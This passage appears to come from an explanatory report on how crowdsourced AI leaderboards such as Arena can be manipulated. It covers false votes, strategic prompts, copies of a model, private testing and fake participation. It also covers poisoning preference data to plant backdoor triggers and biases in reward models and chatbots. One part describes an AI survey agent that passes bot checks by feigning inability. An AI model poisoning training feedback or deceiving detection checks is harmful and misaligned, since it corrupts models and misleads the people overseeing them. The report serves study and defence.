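Arena's founders originally treated models with overlapping intervals as tied, which also makes small manipulations less rewarding. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a similar rule by requiring that the lower end of the rising model's interval exceed the upper end of the other's. On average, this took 13 times as many edits as just swapping the models' order. In the 57,477-vote dataset, swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place took 2 deletions, but separating their intervals in the new order took 19. When the edits were added votes with a chosen outcome, swapping the models took 2 votes and separating their intervals took 26.

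The increase is so large because the models were nearly tied. In the two-model example, a 2-point gap corresponds to a lead of 58 wins in 10,000 battles, while chance could easily shift the lead by about 200. An attacker therefore needs 58 votes to draw level but roughly 250, more than four times as many, to create a lead that exceeds the margin of error. With a 20-point gap, the attacker needs 576 votes to draw level and about 780 to exceed the margin, an increase of only a third. The rule gives the most protection when the models are closest, which is also when a simple ranking is easiest to disturb.

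The 13-fold average has other limitations. It includes tennis and basketball datasets as well as AI leaderboards, and in most of the datasets, the researchers tested positions well below first place. Some changes were impossible within their cap of 5% of the votes.

The rule also doesn't stop an attacker who would be content with a tie. If two models share first place whenever their intervals overlap, an attacker can force the leader to share first place without giving another model a clear lead. Huang and colleagues found datasets in which deleting a small fraction of the votes had this effect. A developer might still gain from advertising a joint first place, but someone who has bet on a single winner would gain only if the bet's rules broke the tie in their favour.

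### Careless voters

Some visitors cast bad votes without trying to change the ranking. They click at random to see the models' names, or choose an answer without reading both. Zhao and colleagues simulated such voters by replacing 10% of the votes in the same public dataset with random ones, then tracked three of the 64 models. Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st. When 1% of the votes were random, only one of the three moved, by two places.

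Random votes don't favour any particular model, which probably explains why one model rose while another fell. More predictably, they shrink the gaps between models. If 10% of voters in the two-model example chose at random, the stronger model's share would fall from 52.9% to 52.6%, and its lead from 20 points to 18. An attacker would then need about 518 votes instead of 576 to make the two models tie. Careless voters therefore help an attacker a little, but they wouldn't normally reverse the order of two models unless the models were already close.

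A deliberate attacker moves a model further than random voting does with the same share of votes. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to the tested model instead of making them random, all three models rose by at least four places. Together, the three appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so they had relatively few honest votes to offset the false ones.

Nobody has measured what share of Arena's visitors vote carelessly, which would be difficult because careful voters often disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on features such as reasoning and writing style, with no time limit. The students' agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means complete agreement. It was low even when one model was much stronger than the other.

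## How can a developer tilt a ranking without casting a false vote?

A ranking also depends on which questions people ask, which models take part and which scores the site publishes. A developer can influence all of these even when every voter honestly picks the better answer, so a filter for bots or false votes would not detect the influence.

### Choosing the questions

Every model is better at some things than others, so a developer can help its model by sending the site more questions that the model answers well. The people who submit these questions don't need to recognise any model. They vote for the better answer, and the developer's model wins more often than it would on ordinary questions. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting.

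They tested it on the dataset they had used for their false-vote simulations. For each of the 55 models, they found the language in which it ranked highest relative to the others, then added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. The largest gain was 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with extra battles in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian. Adding as few as 500 battles moved some models.

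The largest gains may be partly due to luck. The researchers considered any language with at least 20 battles, and they copied those battles instead of collecting new ones. If a language had only 20, each would be repeated another 500 times, including any lucky wins. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, since models with fewer battles in their best language tended to gain more. A developer who sent new Hungarian prompts to the live site might find the model worse at Hungarian than the old battles suggested.

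Strategic prompting also works without rare languages. When Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge, the largest gain in rank was 14 places. An operator might notice a sudden rise in Croatian prompts, but a rise in mathematics questions could have many innocent causes. The mix of prompts changes over time anyway. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Russian grew from 1% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

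Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that extra Croatian prompts would not make Croatian count for more. They have not tested this, and it could let an attacker shift the ranking with very few votes in a small group. If English had 60,000 battles and Croatian had 20, one Croatian vote would count as much as 3,000 English ones. An operator would probably have to merge small groups or limit their weight.

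Since July 2025, Arena has counted only a limited number of battles for each of its most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This stops people from submitting one favourable question thousands of times, but it doesn't stop them from writing thousands of different questions in the same language.

### Adding other models

A new model can change the order of two existing ones even if no voter changes their mind about either. Suppose two of five voters prefer model A and three prefer model B, so B wins. Then model C joins. A's two supporters rank the models A, C, B, and B's three supporters rank them B, A, C.

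The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. A gets 2 points from each of its two supporters and 1 from each of the other three voters, for a total of 7. B gets 2 points from each of its three supporters and none from the other two voters, for a total of 6. A now wins, although three of the five voters still prefer B.

Bradley-Terry scores can behave the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes of people with different tastes rank the options by Borda count. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this depends on every pair meeting equally often. When they do, the model with the most wins has the highest score. If the five voters judged 100 battles between each pair, A would win 140, B 120 and C 40. B led A by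 70 points before C joined, but A would now lead B by 53. Arena gives less weight to pairs it samples often, which should bring its ranking closer to a Borda count.

A developer gains when the site adds models that usually lose to the developer's model but beat its rivals. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. For each model, they found the other model whose copies would help it most and added ten copies, assuming that each would have the same results as the original. One model rose from 19th to 4th, but the average gain was under three places.

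The developer would not have to supply any votes, because visitors judge whatever models the site shows them. But the simulated change was large. The average model in this dataset had about 3,600 battles, so ten copies would add about 36,000 to the dataset's total of just over 100,000.

When the researchers added copies and then favourable prompts, one model rose 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten.

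A developer would struggle to enter ten copies of another company's model on Arena today. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models", which should exclude relabelled copies. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that sites also refuse to accept many similar models at once. Hays and colleagues doubt that operators can enforce such a limit reliably, because operators often can't inspect a commercial model's files and a developer can disguise a copy with small changes.

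Another remedy is to change how the site adds up the votes. In the harmonic version of the Borda count, a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point and the third gets a third of a point. In the five-voter election, A would have 3.5 points with or without C. B would fall from 4 points to 3.67 when C entered, but would still win. Some real-world evidence comes from two Pacific island countries, Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru, which uses the harmonic version. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, politicians in both countries have nominated extra candidates strategically, but with much less effect in Nauru.

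Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to leaderboards by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. They tested several strengths of this weighting against added copies:

| Strength of harmonic weighting | Largest gain in places | Average gain in places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2.74 |
| 25% | 14 | 2.74 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.63 |
| 75% | 8 | 2.81 |
| 100% | 12 | 4.39 |

The researchers preferred the 75% setting, which nearly halved the largest gain but slightly raised the average gain. This setting also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. By their measure of agreement between the two rankings, roughly 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models would swap order. They didn't test the weighting against false votes or skewed prompts.

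### Entering the same model more than once

A developer can also enter copies of its own model. Two identical models will usually get slightly different scores, because different people vote on them, and the developer can advertise the higher one. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

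To estimate the effect on Arena, they simulated honest votes, treating its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. One extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards, such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard. The best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had few places left to climb. Copying is therefore more useful to a model in a crowded part of the ranking, or to one competing for a narrower title such as best open-weight model.

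Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and the site lets no model score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first one higher. If the first scores 1,490 and the second 1,510, the site lowers the second to 1,490. The developer benefits from a lucky score only if it guessed in advance which copy would be lucky. In the simulations, the rule removed nearly all the gain from copying, without the operator having to identify the copies.

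The rule also made the simulated rankings more accurate, unless developers ranked their own models very inaccurately. But the simulations assumed that every model was on the site from the start. On a live site, a developer could enter one copy, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the previous one, and repeat this until a copy did well.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. The technology site Tech Edition pointed out that it was not the version available to developers. Meta had described it as an experimental chat version and said on its website that it was optimised for conversation.

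Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. According to AI News, the ordinary version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

Arena said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena also promised to update its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the existing rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The votes may well have been sincere, but they ranked a model that developers could not use.

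### Testing in private and releasing the winner

Meta had also tested many other versions before the launch. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers identified the companies mainly by asking the models who had made them, so the counts are approximate. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

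Arena first responded that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the paper's argument. A company that has seen the scores of 27 models can release the one with the highest score, which will partly reflect luck as well as real quality.

The two sides disagreed about how much luck adds to the best score. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing 20 versions would raise it by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for 10 versions. In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

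A rough calculation supports a figure closer to Arena's. If 50 identical models each received 3,000 votes, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high on average. With 27 models and 1,000 votes each, the error would be about 22 points. Even 11 points is more than the gap between first and second place on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

Arena also argued that the error disappears as new votes arrive, but it shrinks only gradually. If a model was chosen based on 1,000 votes and then received 2,000 more, an initial error of 22 points would still be about 7 points in a score based on all 3,000 votes.

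Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on the live site, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. That is correct, but a developer who picks the best of several scores benefits from those chance differences. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their margins overlapped too, so the test can't show how much of the 38-point gap was due to chance.

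Arena defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people like best, and said it was open to every developer. That is a reasonable use of the site, but Arena doesn't need to include the votes used to choose a model in that model's public score. It could discard them and start again after the release.

### Unequal access to battles and data

Private tests also give developers data, because their models receive the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of Arena's prompts with one test model on the site and 19.4% with three. Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users.

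The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The study counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that were only open-weight (29.7%), and together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

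To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. The improvement did not carry over to a general knowledge test, where scores fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

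Arena objected that this test used a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the doubled win rate does not predict results on the live leaderboard. That limits what the test shows, but training on Arena's prompts probably helps somewhat there too, because many of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Removing old models can also affect the ranking. The study found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of commercial ones. If the questions change after a model is removed, its old results no longer reflect how it would perform, yet they still influence the scores of the models it was compared with. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that removing certain models could reorder much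 of a ranking.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version a company tests and to limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. Under its current policy, developers can test several versions, with no stated maximum beyond the site's capacity, and Arena gives them the results privately.

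Arena has adopted some weaker measures. Since September 2025, when a model has first been tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after its release. In its reply to the study, Arena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that tested more than ten models at once. The current rule covers every model first tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

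Arena's rules now address part of the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before its model is publicly available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. In April 2026, the rules also allowed developers to choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The current rules no longer mention this.

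The policy does not require a company to disclose how many versions it tested. Someone who sees a preliminary score therefore can't tell whether it belongs to the only version the company tried or the best of thirty.

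## How much fake participation has been found on live voting and rating sites?

Arena has published no count of the false votes it has found, and the studies of vote rigging all used copies of old voting records. Evidence about live sites comes from operators' statements and a few public incidents. The best measurements come from paid online work, where researchers can set the task and record how people do it.

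### What Arena has disclosed

In January 2025, Arena stated that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". The statement appeared in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a paper by researchers who had warned Arena about the problem in August 2024 and then worked with it on defences. Arena already had bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare, limits on how fast visitors could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. It was adding logins and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. In the statement, Arena didn't say how many users its detection system had flagged, so it may have examined many suspicious accounts and cleared them, or found very few.

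Zhao and colleagues used a script to submit their 100 prompts and tie votes on the live site and saw the models' names afterwards, so the site's defences in October 2024 didn't block them. Their votes may not have counted, because a site can accept a vote and discard it later without telling the voter.

The one public claim of rigging for profit is just as uncertain. In a forum post that is no longer online, an anonymous user described manipulating Arena's ranking after betting on it. Readers of the post put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that a simple script would not get past its protections and that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out their votes. Critics pointed out that Arena had not said it found and removed these particular votes, even though the post described the method in detail. A winning bet doesn't prove that the manipulation worked, because honest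 votes could have produced the same ranking.

Arena's changelog, which begins in July 2025, reports no rigging, suspended accounts or purges of false votes up to 26 October 2026. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, reports none for 4 November to 3 December either. But the changelog is meant for announcing new models and changes in method, and Arena has not promised to list incidents there.

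Arena's changelog describes filters that remove votes. In July 2025, Arena began using a language model to find conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity. It dropped the votes from these conversations, which were just under 4% of votes. This figure doesn't measure rigging, because many people ask a chatbot its name out of curiosity, and the filter misses anyone who recognises a model by its style.

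In September 2025, Arena added a filter for "users who exhibit statistically anomalous voting patterns". Arena said the filter was meant to remove arbitrary votes, which sounds more like careless clicking than an organised campaign, though it might catch both. Arena didn't publish how many users or votes it removed.

Four months later, Arena rebuilt its data processing to apply its filters more consistently to all votes. The rankings hardly changed, though scores moved more on boards with fewer votes. This is mildly reassuring, since a large block of crude false votes would probably have shifted some model's ranking when the filters caught it. The result doesn't show how many false votes the filters could not recognise.

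In July 2026, Claude Fable 5's scores were recalculated without its earlier votes, which is the closest thing to a visible purge. The announcement doesn't include a reason. The cause could equally have been a change to the model, a technical fault or suspicious voting, so the recalculation can't count as a documented incident of fake participation.

Outsiders have little chance of finding a coordinated voting campaign. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena releases a fraction of its data and argues that this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can recalculate scores from the released votes and catch arithmetic errors, but to find coordinated voting they usually need to know which votes came from the same account or network. In its FAQ, Arena describes the public data as prompts, voting outcomes and model pairings, and it removes details that could identify users. This protects users'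 privacy, but it means only Arena can make the most useful checks.

### A suspicious surge that reviewers accepted

Some patterns that look like rigging have an innocent explanation. *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard*, by Rashad, describes an audit of a site that ranks Arabic text-to-speech programs. The audit began after users complained that highly rated voices didn't match their own experience. One model, Audar-TTS-V1-Pro, had won 91 of its 92 battles on 23 July. A proposed filtering rule would have moved it from second place to fifteenth.

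The reviewers decided that the votes were legitimate because the model was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic. Their explanation is statistically plausible. A model that normally wins 80% of its battles should win at least 91 out of 92 only about three times in a hundred million. If it wins 95% of the time among listeners who speak a particular dialect, it should do so about one time in twenty. The surge was therefore strong evidence that these voters differed from the usual ones, but much weaker evidence that they were dishonest.

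The votes alone can't prove the reviewers right, since supporters recruited in the Gulf could have left a similar record. But the case shows how much damage a mistaken filter could do. Removing one day's honest votes would have dropped the model thirteen places, a bigger change than most of the simulated attacks on Arena produced. The case also shows why even a published count of flagged votes is a poor measure of fraud.

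### When the reward is money

Sites that pay for feedback attract another kind of abuse. A user who only wants the payment has no reason to care which model wins. It is easiest for them to choose without reading the responses, and they can earn more by opening more accounts.

Yupp was the largest experiment of this type among sites that compare AI models. It opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors. Users typed a prompt, compared answers from several models and chose the best. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that each choice became part of a "preference data package" for training and evaluating models, and that users received rewards for their feedback. According to the website YesPress, Yupp paid rewards to people in more than 200 countries in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency.

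Those conditions made abuse attractive. A company can easily send digital payments to strangers, and a small reward can be worth much more in one country than in another. Yupp's use of a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, would not have solved the problem, because a blockchain can show that an account submitted a preference and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that a person read the answers.

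No public figures show how much abuse took place. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's revenue, reports that Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing because it had not found enough demand for its product. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI laboratories. YesPress adds that laboratories had moved towards data from experts and towards systems that carry out tasks. Neither account mentions reward abuse. There is no evidence that low-quality feedback contributed to the weak demand, though it could have.

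The 1.3 million figure may also overstate the number of separate people, because some people have a reason to register several times on a site that pays.

Buyers of such data would have trouble spotting random choices from the results. Like careless votes on Arena, random choices shrink the gaps between models but usually leave the order unchanged, so a ranking could look believable even if many of the records the buyer paid for were worthless. The consequences differ when the records train a reward model, because it learns from individual choices as well as from the totals.

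### How often paid workers use AI

Researchers have measured synthetic participation more directly in paid writing tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text instead of typing it. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

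That range reflects different ways of interpreting the evidence. The sample of only 44 adds a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The study dates from the first months after ChatGPT became popular, and is best read as early evidence that the practice was already common on one platform.

In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a later study also from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues reached a similar figure, estimating that about 30% of workers used a language model for a summarising task when they weren't told whether they could. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries written with AI were high quality but resembled each other, which is a serious flaw if the purpose is to learn how people differ.

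In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed about 800 participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for academic research, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer an open-ended survey question. The share of answers written by AI could be much smaller, because the 34% includes anyone who had ever done this. Some users may also not have admitted it, since many researchers forbid the practice.

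These percentages don't apply directly to Arena. A chatbot can write a summary in seconds that would take a worker several minutes, but choosing between two answers takes one click, so a lazy worker would save more time by guessing than by pasting both answers into a chatbot. Arena's ordinary visitors also aren't paid. The figures are more relevant to companies that pay people to write prompts, correct a model's answers or explain their preferences, because those tasks involve the kind of writing that workers were giving to AI.

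### An AI that can pass as a survey respondent

In those studies, people took part themselves and used AI for some of the work, but software can now complete a whole survey by itself. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that adopted an age, education and background, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the person it was imitating.

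Westwood tested the agent on attention checks, which are questions a careful person should get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. It also handled logic puzzles and questions meant to expose software by asking for something that a machine can do easily and most people can't. It avoided detection on those questions by responding as if it couldn't do the task.

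Attention checks can increase the proportion of AI respondents. If a survey has 950 people and 50 AI agents, and the checks remove 10% of the people but almost none of the agents, the share of agents rises from 5% to about 5.5%. The checks still remove people who aren't reading, as intended, but passing them no longer shows that a respondent is human.

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to reverse which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. As with the simulated attacks on leaderboards, the number is small because the candidates were nearly level. These results measure what an agent could do, not how many agents are already answering surveys. Counting them would require a check that agents fail, and Westwood's main finding is that the usual checks no longer work.

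### What other platforms have removed

Some larger platforms publish figures on fake participation, and Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* collects several. Castle sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but the figures come from the platforms. In July 2026, the discussion site Reddit said its systems were revoking nearly two million fake votes a day.

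Artificial streams on the music service Spotify affected a bet like those on Arena's ranking. In June 2026, a sudden rise in streams took the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd to the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Traders on Kalshi had put Todd's chance of having a number-one song that month at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out on the original chart. Castle estimates that buyers of the winning contract could have made about 20 times their stake.

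The fake streams are documented, but there is no public proof that anyone who bet on the song paid for them, and no evidence that Todd or his team were involved. The incident shows that a platform can detect artificial activity too late to affect the payout. One of Polymarket's contracts on Arena's text leaderboard settles based on which company is in first place at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026.

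### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

A platform can't tell from the number of fake votes it removed how many it missed. If Reddit's systems caught 95% of fake votes and never removed a genuine one, two million removals a day would leave about 105,000 fake votes a day in place. If they caught half, two million a day would remain. The published number would be the same in both cases, and it would fall if attackers got better at hiding.

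The same problem arises when a site reports nothing. Suppose a leaderboard has a 50% chance of having been attacked in the past year. If the operator would detect and disclose 90% of attacks, a year without a report lowers that chance to 9%. If it would detect and disclose 10% of them, the chance falls only to 47%, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence that the leaderboard wasn't attacked.

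What the public knows about fake votes depends on disclosure as much as detection. An operator that finds false votes has reason to delete them quietly, since a public report might embarrass the company, worry its customers and show attackers which of their methods failed. A small campaign is also hard to tell apart from ordinary movement in a close ranking, so the operator may never be certain enough to announce one.

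None of this is evidence that Arena's ranking has been rigged, and its statement of January 2025 may have been accurate. Readers can't judge how much weight to give that statement without knowing how often Arena would notice an attack. The company could measure this by having testers secretly cast false votes and counting how many its filters caught. It could remove the rest before they affected the scores.

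## What do false preferences do to a model trained on them?

A leaderboard operator who finds false votes can delete them and recalculate the scores, but if a model has already learned from false preferences, its developer has to train it again or go back to an older version. The damage depends partly on how much of the preference data is false, and also on whether honest records contradict the false ones.

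### How a false record affects training

Reward models and leaderboards both use the gap between two scores to estimate the chance that a person prefers the first answer. If the first answer scores d points higher, that chance is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose honest raters always prefer a polite answer to a rude one, and an attacker reverses 5% of the records. The reward model learns to predict that raters prefer the polite answer 95% of the time, so it scores that answer about 2.9 points higher. A chatbot trained to earn high scores will still be polite. The attacker would have to reverse more than half the records to make the rude answer score higher.

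The attacker needs far fewer false records if they share a feature that honest records lack. If an unusual word appears only in the false records' prompts, every record with that word favours the ruder answer, so the reward model can learn a separate rule for prompts that contain it. Security researchers call the word a trigger and the hidden rule a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

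### Hidden triggers fade before they reach the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested such a trigger on about 42,500 of Anthropic's public comparisons, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger word to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those prompts. A reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 originally favoured the safer answer 73% of the time. After they altered 212 records (0.5%), it did so only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

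Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as many false records as corrupting the reward model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The trigger made the finished 7B and 13B chatbots give harmful answers only when at least 5% of the records were false. The attacker can't choose or label the answers during reinforcement learning, so the chatbot probably has to write a harmful answer by chance before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Training for twice as long lowered the threshold to 3%, as did limiting the attack to one topic.

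In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of attack may also need false data in an earlier training stage. Before developers use preference data, they usually train a chatbot on example answers. When Sanderson and colleagues reversed 5% of the preference records but left the example answers clean, the attack almost never worked. It succeeded on most of their larger models when they also altered 2% of the examples that teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr had also put false records into both stages, although they wrote that their attack worked with clean examples as well.

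Altering only the example answers didn't work either, because later training on clean preferences suppressed the trigger almost completely. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore conclude that both are safe and miss an attack that combines them.

### Repeated training can amplify a preference

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot praise or criticise a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, without any trigger. They used another language model to write answers that mentioned the name, then added preference pairs containing those answers to two public datasets, equal to 1% of one and 4.6% of the other. The resulting 3-billion-parameter reward models scored the planted answers above good original ones 80% to 95% of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%.

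They then had an 11-billion-parameter chatbot write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest, and repeated this twice. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can make a rare habit much more common. If 1% of answers mention a brand and the reward model always ranks those first, the winning answer will mention the brand for about 28% of prompts. If 5% of answers mention it, that rises to about 81%.

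The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of name, attitude and dataset, where success meant that the intended mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, favourable mentions appeared for at least 95% of prompts. A developer would easily notice a chatbot that praised Coca Cola in almost every answer, so a careful attacker would have to aim for a smaller effect. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five of those attempts it appeared for 3% of prompts or fewer.

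In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made LLaMA-7B write longer answers by reversing 5% of the labels in a dataset of 330,000 pairs, without adding any answers. The resulting chatbot gave a longer answer than a normally trained one for 73% of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%, so a safety test might not have revealed the attack.

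This attack didn't need a trigger, probably because honest preferences about length were weak. The clean reward model already scored the longer answer higher in 42% of test pairs, and the false labels raised that to 50%. But Wang and colleagues could see the whole dataset and chose the pairs that suited their purpose. When they instead flipped labels at random among pairs where the shorter answer had won, the chatbot's answers were longer for only 57% of prompts.

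### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot to make each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far it moves from the original model. DPO has no separate reinforcement-learning stage in which the effect of a false preference might weaken.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on three 7-billion-parameter models with the same Anthropic data. Attacks with a trigger worked when about 4% to 5% of the records, chosen at random, were false, much as they had with a reward model. The researchers then trained a clean copy of the target model and used it to find the most influential records. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the answers 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness after the researchers reversed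 the most influential 0.5% of records, and 3.43 after they reversed a random 4%.

An outsider would struggle to choose records this well, because the most influential ones differ between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of records, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. Without a trigger, the attack required poisoning about 25% of the data, even with careful selection. This would be expected if honest records about harmful requests outweigh the false ones.

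Later work suggests that a model can learn a false preference without reliably acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO training pairs taught models to speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on Pythia but only 7% on Qwen. The models learned to assign the planted answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but this only partly carried over to what they wrote.

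### Planting content with ordinary feedback buttons

Most of these attackers could edit the training records. An ordinary chatbot user can only write a prompt and rate the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is enough. A simulated user got the chatbot to sometimes repeat a false statement and gave it a thumbs-up when it did. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and used them to train Zephyr 7B, mainly with a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes.

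With 200 false records out of 2,000, the model chose a made-up claim about an imaginary animal in 51% to 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. Random guessing would give 50%, so 51% could mean the model had become unsure, not that it believed the claim. The effect was stronger for false financial news, where the figure rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% with 100 false records and 10,000 honest ones. The honest feedback was about other subjects, so it did little to contradict the false news.

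False records had much less effect on the model's answers to open questions. When the researchers asked about the animal or the news without offering a choice, the model still gave its original kind of answer, even after training on 5,000 records, 40% of them false. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false records out of 10,000, the model produced the planted content in 16% of its answers. It was easier to plant a bad habit. After training on 2,000 records, 200 of them false, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to programming tasks.

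Hillel and colleagues also repeated the imaginary-animal test with DPO. They described the effects as comparable, but the numbers were much lower, at about 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones. The study therefore shows that ordinary ratings can influence what a model writes, but not that a few hundred votes can reliably make a chatbot tell everyone a chosen falsehood.

The attack only works if the user puts the false statement into the prompt for the chatbot to repeat. A developer could exploit this by refusing to train on ratings of answers that mostly repeat the user's own words, although the study did not test this defense.

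### When honest votes shifted a deployed model

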